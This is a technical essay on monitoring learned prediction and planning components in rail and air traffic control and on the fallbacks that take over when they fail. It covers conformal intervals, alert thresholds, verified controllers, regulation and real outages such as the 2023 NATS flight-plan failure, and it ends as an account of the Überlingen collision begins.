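Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen average frequency. It works with any model, provided that developers have past cases they did not use for training. Let n be the number of these calibration cases and α the permitted share of misses. The developers calculate the size of the model's error in each case, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

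k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the forecast plus or minus that error.

Suppose a delay predictor's errors on nine past trains were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.3, 4 and 15 minutes, and the railway wants 80 per cent coverage. Including the new train makes ten, and 80 per cent of ten is eight, so the margin is the eighth-smallest past error, 4 minutes. For a forecast delay of 6 minutes, the interval runs from 2 to 10 minutes. If the new train is comparable to the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked by size, so the probability that it is no larger than the eighth of the past errors is at least 80 per cent.

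This basic version gives every train the same margin, so it cannot show which forecasts are unreliable. Developers can divide each error by the case's estimated difficulty, which gives difficult cases wider intervals. A monitor can then flag intervals that are too wide for the decision. For example, if train A is forecast to reach a junction between 9:58 and 10:06 and train B between 10:04 and 10:12, the forecasts are not precise enough to decide which should go first.

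*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same ranking to set an alert threshold for a given miss rate. Developers of a conflict detector with 99 known conflicts could sort their scores and alert at or above the fifth lowest. The detector would then miss about 5 in 100 new conflicts. For a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, they would need 999 known conflicts, or about ten million aircraft pairs if 1 in 10,000 is a conflict. The guarantee on the miss rate does not limit false alerts.

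### Why average coverage can hide failures

The guarantee applies to the average across all cases. Suppose 5 per cent of forecasts are made during disruptions, and a 90 per cent interval contains the actual delay in only 14 per cent of those forecasts but 94 per cent of the rest. The average is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14, or 90 per cent, so the interval meets its target even though it misses 86 per cent of delays during disruptions, when the dispatcher most needs it.

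Calibrating each group of cases separately can help if the groups are known in advance. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reports meeting a 99 per cent coverage target in each of ten classes of railway track-circuit failure. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) compared three conformal methods for ambulance travel times in Skåne, Sweden. With a target of 90 per cent, the most stable method kept its coverage between 88.9 and 91.6 per cent across four groups of trip distances. Trip distance is known before the ambulance leaves, but a train can't be assigned to a "long disruption" group until it is known that the disruption will be long.

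Rare groups also provide few calibration cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that the usual coverage guarantee loses much of its relevance with small datasets. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn, so coverage can fall below the target for the sample they actually drew. With nine independent errors and an 80 per cent target, the true coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 999 errors. But 999 errors from a single stormy day are not independent and may be a poor guide to the next storm.

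### What happens when conditions change

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order. A storm breaks this assumption. If it doubles all nine errors in the example, only six remain within 4 minutes, so coverage is roughly two thirds instead of 80 per cent. In the eight pandemic tasks, the drop in coverage ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

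*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This restores the guarantee if the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and developers know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. It might help when a railway runs more trains of a familiar type, but it does not help when a blocked track makes the same inputs lead to longer delays.

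Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the interval after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. With a target of 10 per cent misses and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.5 points. Starting from 10 per cent, three misses in a row take αₜ below zero and make the interval infinitely wide. A monitor can use that infinite width as a trigger.

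The method keeps the long-run miss rate on target, but it can still miss often at the start of a disruption and rarely on quiet days. It also needs results to learn from, and a forecast for 30 minutes ahead normally takes 30 minutes to check. A stranded train delays the result further. Developers could count a miss as soon as a train is later than its predicted interval allows.

### Tests on trains and aircraft

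Elliker and colleagues tested non-conformal intervals on Belgian trains. Their model simulated 50 possible futures for each snapshot of the network and used their spread to set the interval. Intervals meant to contain 80 per cent of true delays contained only about 70 per cent, which the researchers attribute to extreme delays that the simulations rarely produced. Coverage during major disruptions may well be lower, because the test included only arrivals within 30 minutes of the snapshot and so did not score a train that stood still for an hour. Conformal calibration could raise average coverage to 80 per cent, but mostly by widening the intervals of trains that were not seriously delayed.

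The shape of the assumed distribution also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks* (2026) found that a skewed, long-tailed distribution was the most robust for long journeys and extreme delays. Its model forecasts travel times when staff report a disruption as resolved, so it cannot help at the start of one. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) used a symmetrical normal distribution and no weather data to predict landing times at Incheon airport in South Korea, and lists both choices as limitations. The symmetry is a limitation because a holding pattern can easily add ten minutes to a flight, but little can save that much time so close to landing.

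For conflict detection, an interval has to hold along the whole predicted path. Dividing the allowed error rate among the time steps achieves this but makes the intervals very wide. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) tested calculating the intervals for all time steps together, using predicted altitudes. These intervals contained the whole path 95.3 per cent of the time, against 99.3 per cent when the error rate was divided, but they were narrower, which would mean fewer false conflicts between aircraft at neighbouring levels. These averages do not show how often either method's intervals would contain the path of an aircraft that climbs unexpectedly.

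### The cost of the trigger threshold

A monitor that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If 0.1 per cent of those checks trigger falsely, the monitor produces about 1.4 false triggers a day, and the chance of at least one in an eight-hour shift is 38 per cent. Six such monitors, any of which can trigger the fallback, would produce about 8.6 false triggers a day.

If the learned component fails once a month and the monitor catches nine failures in ten, the monitor will produce an average of about 43 false triggers and 0.9 real ones in a 30-day month, so only 2 per cent of triggers will be genuine. To get one false trigger a month, the engineers would have to cut the false-trigger rate to about 0.002 per cent per check.

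A system could also require two bad checks in a row. If false triggers were independent, this would reduce them to one in nearly two years. But the cause of a false trigger often lasts longer than a minute. If half of all false triggers recur at the next check, about 0.7 a day would remain. Waiting for the second check also delays the response by a minute, which may be too long when two aircraft are flying head-on.

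### Switching back

A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth between the learned component and its fallback. If the age limit for radar data is 20 seconds and the age varies between 12 and 24 seconds, the learned component drops out and returns every few rotations of the radar. In rail, the learned plan might send train A through a junction first while the fallback plan sends train B first, so each switch would reverse their order.

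Engineers can prevent the system from repeatedly switching the learned component off and on by setting a stricter limit for returning to it than for leaving it, and by requiring a minimum wait. For example, the system could stop using the component when data is more than 20 seconds old and return to it only after the age has stayed below 14 seconds for ten minutes. The wait also means that each false trigger keeps the component out of service for longer. At 1.4 false triggers a day, a ten-minute wait removes it for about 14 minutes a day, and an hour's wait for nearly an hour and a half.

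The wait should last at least until the fault has left the model's inputs. RIDE's models use each train's last 15 events, which probably cover about 40 minutes, so gaps could remain in the inputs for that long after a frozen feed recovers unless the railway fills in the missing reports. The effects of spoofing can also continue after the false signals stop. During the wait, the learned component can run in the background while the monitor compares its forecasts with what happens. Even when the forecasts are good again, the dispatcher may want to wait until the trains under the fallback plan have cleared the junction.

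## What takes over when the learned component fails

When a monitor rejects an output, the controller or dispatcher still has to decide what to do. For one of the Madrid conflict detectors, Pérez-Castán and colleagues set limits on each input, based on the training data, and specified that the tool should disregard any sample outside them. The controller would then get no prediction for that pair of aircraft. The study dealt only with the learning process and left for later work what should protect the aircraft in such cases.

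There are six main kinds of fallback, and most systems would need more than one.

| Fallback | Trigger | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler predictor | The monitor rejects a forecast | Uses the last known delay or a straight flight path | Less accurate forecasts |
| Conventional optimiser | The learned method finds no feasible plan in time | Searches for a plan without the learned component | Computing time, and often a poorer plan |
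| Last valid or stored plan | No new plan is available | Keeps or retrieves an earlier plan | A poor fit to the current situation |
| Verified controller | A learned command could lead to an unsafe state | Overrides the command | Some unnecessary interventions |
| Traffic reduction | Demand exceeds what the remaining system can handle | Holds back trains or flights | Delay, and a slow start |
| Human operator | An alarm, or the operator's own doubts | Takes over the task | Extra workload, and time to take over |

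### Simpler predictors and conventional optimisers

Switching to a fallback does the least harm in delay prediction. If a railway used the translation baseline instead of RIDE's graph neural network for a typical 5 per cent of its forecasts, the average error would rise only from 73.6 to 74.8 seconds. But a monitor is more likely to trigger the switch on unusual days. When delay grew by more than ten minutes, the baseline's error was 290 seconds larger than the network's.

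The baseline is also useless when the feed freezes, because it uses the same delay reports as the learned model. In that case, a dispatcher would do better using the printed timetable and a telephone.

The simplest substitute for a learned conflict detector is to project both aircraft along straight paths. This needs no training data, so it works equally well for rare and common encounters, but it misses planned manoeuvres. Suppose one aircraft is flying 2,000 feet above another and will start to descend towards it in three minutes. A straight projection shows no conflict until the descent begins. At 2,000 feet per minute, that leaves 30 seconds before the vertical distance falls below 1,000 feet.

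Rescheduling tools can fall back on a conventional optimiser, as the Dresden method does when it cannot repair a plan. But the optimiser may run short of time unless both run from the start. If the learned method fails after 120 of the 180 seconds available, the optimiser has only 60 left. A fast heuristic can provide a plan in the meantime, but the one in the Dresden test sometimes found none, so it would also need a fallback.

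### Last valid plans and stored plans

If a rescheduling tool stops working at 10:15, its plan from 10:14 still gives every train a route and a place in the order. Dispatchers can follow that plan until a new delay or closure makes one of its steps impossible. On a busy line this may happen within a few minutes, so they have to keep checking the plan against the trains' actual positions.

Railways also prepare plans in advance. Global Railway Review reports that Avanti West Coast, a British intercity operator, has begun a one-year trial of a timetable optimisation tool. Staff enter a line closure, speed restriction or other incident, and the program recommends a new timetable. It stores each scenario so staff can reuse the plan in similar situations. The trial covers routes between England and Scotland and in North Wales, which are particularly vulnerable to severe weather.

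The article describes the tool as simulation and optimisation and does not mention machine learning, so the trial does not test a fallback for a learned component. The tool's bank of plans could serve as one if staff could still open the plans when the software was down. Avanti has not yet assessed whether the tool can also help deploy crews and manage the fleet. Until it does, staff presumably have to check separately that each plan has enough drivers and trains.

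A bank of plans grows quickly if it has to cover combinations of events. A route with 40 sections and three timetable patterns needs 120 plans to cover every closure of a single section, and another 2,340 to cover every closure of two sections at once. The bank will therefore cover common disruptions long before it covers rare ones, which are also the hardest for a learned tool to handle. Each new timetable can also make the stored plans out of date.

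In air traffic control, the instructions that pilots already have can serve as a stored plan. If a tool ensures separation, which the Hawk agent did not always do, its last instructions keep the aircraft apart after it fails, and the controller has time to take over. If keeping two aircraft apart depended on a turn that the tool had not yet requested, the controller has to find that conflict at once.

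### Verified controllers that override learned ones

The Simplex pattern, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, combines a high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch lets the high-performance controller act as long as the simple one could still bring the system to safety. The high-performance controller can therefore be a learned component, and engineers don't have to prove that it is always right. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft systems, uses a similar arrangement called run-time assurance.

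The timing of the switch is the hard part. Suppose a learned component controls a train's speed and a verified one can apply the brakes. The distance the train needs to stop is

s = v · t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect and b the deceleration. At 40 metres per second (144 km/h), with a delay of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs 1,263 metres. If the switch makes one check per second, it also has to allow for the worst the learned component could do before the next check. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² for that second would raise the necessary distance to 1,333 metres, so the verified controller has to take over at that point.

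The guarantee depends on the assumptions in the calculation. On slippery rails with a deceleration of 0.4 m/s², the train would need 2,212 metres to stop, so switching at 1,333 metres would be far too late. Engineers can assume poor rails all the time, but the system will then brake earlier than necessary on dry days.

For aircraft, the verified controller needs an escape manoeuvre instead of a stop. Suppose two aircraft at the same level approach head-on at 450 knots each. An instruction and response take 30 seconds, and climbing 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes another 40 seconds. The aircraft close 17.5 nautical miles in that time, and they must be vertically separated before they are 5 nautical miles apart. The switch therefore has to act when they are still 22.5 nautical miles apart, even if the learned component was about to order a turn that would have worked.

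This pattern suits decisions with a clear boundary between safe and unsafe. It can't do much about a poor rescheduling plan, because no such boundary separates a plan that causes 60 minutes of delay from one that causes 100.

### Why trains can stop and aircraft cannot

A train stopped at a red signal is almost always safe from collision, because the interlocking and train protection keep other trains away. Railway engineers can therefore design equipment so that a fault stops the train. But stopping blocks the line, and it can be dangerous if the train is on fire in a tunnel or if passengers in an overheated train force the doors and climb onto the track. So a dispatcher who loses a planning tool will usually prefer to bring trains to the next station, but can still stop them if that plan fails.

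An aircraft cannot stop and wait as a train can, because it must keep moving to stay in the air and has to land before its fuel runs out. If a conflict detector fails with 12 aircraft in a sector, all 12 still need separation, and others are already on their way. Controllers can hold departures on the ground and send airborne aircraft into holding patterns, but they have to keep the holding aircraft apart too. The fallback in air traffic control is therefore to continue with less traffic, which takes time to arrange.

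### What happens to a sector's capacity

Suppose a sector can take 40 aircraft an hour with a learned conflict detector and 25 without it. If each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector, 40 an hour means ten aircraft at a time and 45 pairs to check, while 25 an hour means about six aircraft and 15 pairs. Cutting traffic by three eighths cuts the number of pairs by two thirds, which is why a moderate restriction can help a controller considerably.

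Restrictions don't act immediately, because flights that are already airborne keep arriving. If they take 30 minutes to act, the number of aircraft beyond the fallback's capacity is

(40 − 25) × 0.5 = 7.5

These aircraft must either enter an overloaded sector or wait in neighbouring ones. If they wait, the last one to arrive before the restrictions take effect is delayed by 18 minutes, since the sector accepts one aircraft every 2.4 minutes. Restricting arrivals to 25 an hour would then only stop the queue from growing, while restricting them to 20 an hour would let the sector clear it in another 90 minutes. By then, the aircraft would have waited a total of 450 minutes because of the failure, even if engineers had repaired the detector after the first half hour and the supervisor had kept the restrictions in place as a precaution.

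Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before its deadline. It is the deadline minus the action's lead time. If maintenance will take the detector out of service at 10:00 and traffic restrictions need 30 minutes to take effect, the supervisor must impose them by 9:30. A sudden software crash comes without warning, so the only protection is to keep traffic lower beforehand.

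| Arrivals per hour | Warning before the failure | Aircraft beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 7.5 |
| 40 | 20 minutes | 2.5 |
| 40 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 32 | None | 3.5 |
| 29 | None | 2 |
| 25 | None | 0 |

If the controller and the neighbouring sectors could absorb two extra aircraft, the provider would have to limit traffic to 29 an hour, which is 11 fewer flights in every busy hour, or 110 over a ten-hour day. Switching early would displace far fewer flights. Even an oversensitive monitor with 1.4 false triggers a day, each reducing traffic by 15 flights for an hour, would displace only about 21 a day. But early switching helps only with failures that develop slowly enough for a monitor to detect early. For sudden failures, the provider has to accept either the permanent limit or an occasional overload.

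The fallback's capacity also varies. Mussi and colleagues list bad weather, military use of airspace, equipment failures and staff availability among the factors that affect a sector. If a storm reduced the fallback's capacity to 18 aircraft an hour before arrivals fell, the excess would be 11 instead of 7.5.

A supervisor could also split the sector to give each controller fewer aircraft, but this requires a second controller. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) includes staff reductions among the efficiency gains that create pressure for automation. A provider that had used a learned tool to reduce staffing might have nobody to open the extra sector when the tool failed.

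### Why fallbacks must be independent

A backup adds much less protection if a fault that disables the main system can also disable the backup. Suppose a conflict detector and a safety net each miss 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same encounter 1 time in a million. If 5 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both miss about 1 in 20,000, which is about fifty times as many.

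The last safeguards in rail and air traffic are useful because they work without the learned planning tools. They still need their own inputs, and each protects against only some errors.

| Barrier | Main inputs | Protection | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | Track occupancy and the position of points | Blocks conflicting routes | Correct a bad train order or resolve a deadlock |
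| Train protection | Signals or movement permissions, and the train's speed | Brakes after a missed stop signal and, in many systems, for excess speed | Detect a train that the track equipment has lost |
| Short-term conflict alert | Aircraft tracks on the ground | Warns the controller | See a conflict that false tracks hide |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Transponder replies and altimeters | Tells pilots to climb or descend | Keep aircraft 5 miles apart or relieve an overloaded sector |

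An interlocking that works correctly will still carry out a bad dispatching plan if the plan is safe. If a learned dispatching tool sends a slow freight train ahead of an express, the interlocking will set the route, and the express will follow the freight train for the next 40 kilometres.

Airborne collision avoidance equipment is fairly independent of ground systems. It sends a radio signal to the other aircraft's transponder and calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. A frozen ground radar feed does not affect it, and a false satellite position does not change the measured distance. But it relies on the altitude the other aircraft reports in its reply. If two aircraft are at the same level and one reports an altitude 1,000 feet too high, the controller's display, the learned detector, the short-term alert and the collision avoidance equipment can all show them as safely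 separated.

Satellite navigation is another shared input. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) describes jamming and spoofing as a threat to the whole aviation system because they can affect communication, navigation, surveillance and flight systems at once. Conventional navigation, which uses ground radio beacons, is an independent alternative. However, a 2018 EU regulation restricts most conventional procedures from 6 June 2030, except as a contingency and for landings in very poor visibility. EASA has concluded that the regulation needs to change to address the restrictions' negative effects and better support contingency measures.

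A safety net's training data should also be independent of the conflict detector's. If developers trained both on the same recorded traffic, both could be weak on the same rare encounters, even if they ran on separate computers. Researchers are considering replacing today's conventional safety nets with learned ones. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June 2026, describes great potential for such systems in collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

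### How well controllers take over

A human operator backs up most of the other fallbacks, but experiments suggest that people who have been relying on an aid are less able to take over than people who have been working without it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with an aid that pointed out future conflicts. The simulation assumed that pilots choose their own routes, which makes conflicts harder to foresee. The aid helped when it was reliable, but when it failed to point out a conflict, more controllers missed that conflict than when they worked without any aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often.

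Some results for imperfect aids are encouraging. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment with 24 participants, half in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each worked without an aid, with a reliable aid that proposed solutions to conflicts, and with two versions of an unreliable aid, which differed in whether participants had a short or a long time before a secondary conflict. Overall, the aid improved performance and reduced workload.

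The two findings are compatible, because an aid can reduce the total number of missed conflicts and still make each of its own failures more dangerous. Suppose controllers find 90 per cent of conflicts without an aid. With one, they act on every correct alert but find only 60 per cent of the conflicts that the aid misses. The share of conflicts that both miss is then

(1 − recall of the aid) × 0.4

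A controller using an aid with 95 per cent recall would miss 2 per cent of conflicts, compared with 10 per cent without it. The benefit disappears if the aid's recall falls to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the recall of the static Madrid detector, the controller and aid together would miss 14 per cent, more than the controller alone. The percentages for the controllers are assumptions, but they show why an outdated detector can be worse than none, even when a controller is watching.

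In the example, the controllers did not know that the aid had failed. With an alarm, they would have known to search the display themselves, but they would still have needed time to understand the traffic. At a shift change, the outgoing controller explains the traffic to the incoming one, but controllers get no such briefing when a detector fails. In the earlier example, the monitor had three minutes to flag a failed detector. If the controller needed two of those minutes to understand the traffic, the monitor would have only one minute to flag the failure.

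Skills may decline as well, and a simulator session cannot measure how years of reliance on a tool would affect them. Mussi and colleagues argue that systems which take over cognitive tasks must preserve human skills, but people get little practice working without a component that rarely fails. If it fails for one shift a month and five teams share the sector, each team will experience a failure about once every five months. If the failures are random, about one team in eleven will go a year without one. Providers could switch the component off during quiet shifts or practise failures in a simulator. Switching it off during quiet shifts is safer than doing so during busy ones, but it doesn't prepare a team for a failure in heavy traffic.

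EASA expects learned systems to bring new kinds of human error too. Users may neglect a task or forget to look up information because they assume the system is handling it. Their training may not have prepared them to recognise failures that cascade through the system. Being nominally responsible for separation does not prevent a controller from making any of these errors.

### What EASA asks for

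EASA has set out most of its expectations for fallbacks in concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. In it, EASA accepts that developers may be unable to fully explain or assure a learned component, in which case they should decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection.

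One option is to monitor the component's output and, if necessary, deactivate the system and let a traditional backup, such as a safety net, take over. Another is to let users switch off the learned function so that its errors do not distract them. The safety assessment has to cover these measures and may require the backup to be independent of the learned component. EASA does not let developers use a backup to make up for an incomplete safety assessment or poor information security.

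When a system fails, it should report to users what went wrong, why, and how the failure affects the results. Where applicable, users should also get a contingency plan, such as a backup system or a manual process, and an estimate of when normal service will return. This specification suits a crash or a lost data feed, but it is much harder to meet when a detector has accepted a spoofed position, because the system does not detect the error. These objectives also do not specify a maximum takeover time or a minimum fallback capacity, so a provider would have to work out figures like those in the sector example.

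Aviation assigns software an assurance level according to how serious its failure would be. For air traffic software, EASA will also initially limit learned components to the two less demanding of four levels. A conflict detector's level is based on what its failure could cause, which depends partly on whether controllers would notice in time. The human fallback is therefore part of the case for using the detector at all, and the experiments with controllers are reason to examine that fallback critically.

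In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 August. The proposal explores advanced automation in which the user may be remote or not present at all (EASA, 2026). A human could then no longer serve as the immediate fallback, so automatic fallbacks would have to be stronger.

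### Aviation rules and standards still in progress

Binding European requirements are still on the way. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March, but by September EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, which is to contain requirements for specific parts of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The regulations EASA lists in connection with this work include those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences, so the eventual rules could cover both the learned component and the training of the person who takes over from it.

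Industry is writing a technical standard in parallel. ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. It applies to equipment on the ground as well as in aircraft, according to EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body preparing it with SAE International. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A companion report on human factors has the same target date, and one on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, developers have EASA's guidance but no agreed industry method for showing that they have followed it.

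### The EU AI Act and rail standards

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. For an air traffic tool, this can only mean stopping the software safely, because aircraft in flight cannot stop. Under the Act, developers can also make high-risk systems robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

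Most of these requirements apply to aviation and rail products only indirectly, because the Act obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it makes rules under existing aviation and rail law. Article 108 creates this obligation for aviation, and Article 106 for rail interoperability. EASA drafted its first proposal in response to Article 108. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention rail or air traffic.

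In June 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The amending law also changes the EU's basic aviation regulation, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The dates of the sector rules will matter more for learned components in trains and air traffic systems, because those rules have to turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones.

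Existing rail standards deal with failures, but mainly for signalling. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, requires that no single fault create a hazard. Once the equipment detects a fault, it must enter a safe state and stay there. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers how developers write and check railway software. These standards protect the interlocking from many of the faults that could affect a learned planning tool.

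A dispatching tool above an independent interlocking is less clearly a safety component, so the strictest requirements may not apply to it. The EU's technical specification for rail operations does apply. It requires infrastructure managers to agree contingency measures for degraded running with train operators and to publish them, but it leaves the content of those measures largely to the railway. An infrastructure manager that came to rely on learned rescheduling would have to decide how many trains its dispatchers could handle without it, and how quickly they could reduce the service to that number.

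## What happened when a fallback was missing or failed

The outages and the collision in this section involved conventional software, cables, radar and human decisions. No learned component appears as a cause in any of the accounts, so they are not evidence of how often such components fail. The cases are still relevant because they show how a backup performs when controllers suddenly depend on it, and a controller who loses flight data needs much the same help whatever kind of program supplied it. But investigators and journalists pay most attention to backups that failed or left passengers stranded, so these cases don't show how often backups work.

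### One flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for British airports, the NATS program that prepares flight plans for controllers failed. An independent panel investigated for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, and reported its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

At 08:32, the program received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. A European system had added waypoints to the plan, but the program accepted an exit point only if it was also in the airline's original version. It rejected two candidates for this reason and then came to DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL was in the original plan, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed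 to leave British airspace long before it entered.

The program treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup computer then took over. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it also disconnected itself when it received the same plan. The plan was valid, but both computers were out of action about 20 seconds after it arrived.

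The remaining fallback was to enter flight plans by hand. Staff at the Swanwick control centre had seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans the program rejected. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours, but this grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or level. NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes by hand for only about two hours. It limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60, and to 30 from 13:00.

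The repair took hours because the message system sent the same plan again each time engineers reconnected the program. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and arrived after three and a quarter hours. After four hours, NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, but some restrictions stayed in place until 18:03. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure. It put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, and the CAA estimated that more than 700,000 people were affected.

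NATS and Frequentis Comsoft argued that no reasonable test could have found the fault beforehand, because the program had processed over 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. By the 3/n rule, that record supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 5 million plans. Since the program entered service in 2018, that rate would still allow a failure every couple of years. A stronger objection, raised by the panel, was that NATS's specification had required the program to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic. A test based on the specification could have exposed the omission before a real flight did.

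The panel and NATS also disagreed about whether the program should have stopped. NATS said the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so the safest response was to stop and raise an alarm. The panel thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed in discussions that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main computer.

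NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock in the seven busiest months, could manually provide 80 per cent of the program's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves only if a failure on this scale occurred at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors, which would create a safety risk. The panel accepted that this option was not justified, but recommended looking for cheaper ways to keep more traffic moving.

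### The radar fault of July 2025

On 30 July 2025, a radar fault at Swanwick affected most of England and Wales. NATS switched quickly to its backup system and reduced traffic during the switch. A government source said the failure lasted around 20 minutes, according to Newswav's *air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem* (2025). NATS said the fault was first reported at 16:05 and the system was fully operational at 17:10, according to Value the Markets' *UK authorities and airlines demand answers from air traffic control operator*. Airlines cancelled more than 150 flights.

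The backup worked, but aircraft and crews still missed their places in the day's schedule. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in the previous section's sector example, where a half-hour loss of capacity created a queue that took another 90 minutes to clear. NATS was still using the backup the next day while it investigated, which presumably left it less protected if something else failed.

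Two large airlines accused NATS of failing to learn from the 2023 failure. That seems unfair on the known facts, because the 2023 backup failed within seconds, while the 2025 backup kept supplying controllers with radar data. Topham (2025) reported in *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting* that Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, called the fault an isolated event.

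### The lines into Philadelphia

Controllers in Philadelphia have handled flights approaching Newark, one of New York's main airports, since the FAA moved the work there from Long Island in 2024. In spring 2025, an outage led the FAA to stop Newark-bound flights from taking off. Days later, the controllers' radio failed for about two seconds, according to KSL's *Fiber cut by construction crew leads to ground stop and delays*. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers only 0.14 nautical miles in that time, but a controller cannot know during a radio failure how long it will last.

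On the morning of 21 September 2026, a circuit failed on the Philadelphia centre's main communications line. When the system tried to switch to the backup line, workers discovered that someone had cut its fibre. Controllers had no radar or communications for hours, according to Funk (2026), in *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems*. Before the outage, the FAA had said that upgrades would soften the effect of new outages, and the Department of Transportation had then added a fibre-optic cable between Philadelphia and New York.

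The FAA stopped or restricted arrivals at several major airports. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 until just after 17:20, and airlines cancelled more than 600 flights there. By that night, airlines had delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights across the country, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*.

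Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed an Amtrak construction crew for the cut. But NJ Transit, New Jersey's public transport operator, said the next day that its own crew had cut the cable while working 10 feet from the utility markings. It also said the cable was only the backup, as Kriegstein (2026) reported in *Flight fiasco lingers as delays at JFK, LaGuardia and EWR persist*. The cut alone should have done little harm, but it mattered because the main line failed the same day.

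The accounts do not establish how long the backup had been broken when the system tried to use it. Undetected breaks greatly increase the risk of losing both lines. Suppose a backup breaks once a year and takes half a day to repair. If engineers notice the break immediately, the backup is unavailable 0.14 per cent of the time. If they find it only in a monthly test, the backup stays broken for an average of 15 days before repair begins and is unavailable 4.2 per cent of the time, about 30 times as much. The same applies to an idle backup for a learned component, such as a conventional optimiser that nobody has run since the last timetable change.

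The fibre cut happened on the day the FAA launched SMART, the learned planning tool. FedScoop reported that at the launch event, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said of the physical fibre lines, "there's one redundancy and if we lose that, there's no more". He wants data to travel through cloud services with several routes. More routes would help against cut cables but not against a software fault they all share, as the British flight-planning failure showed.

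### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the sequence of events.

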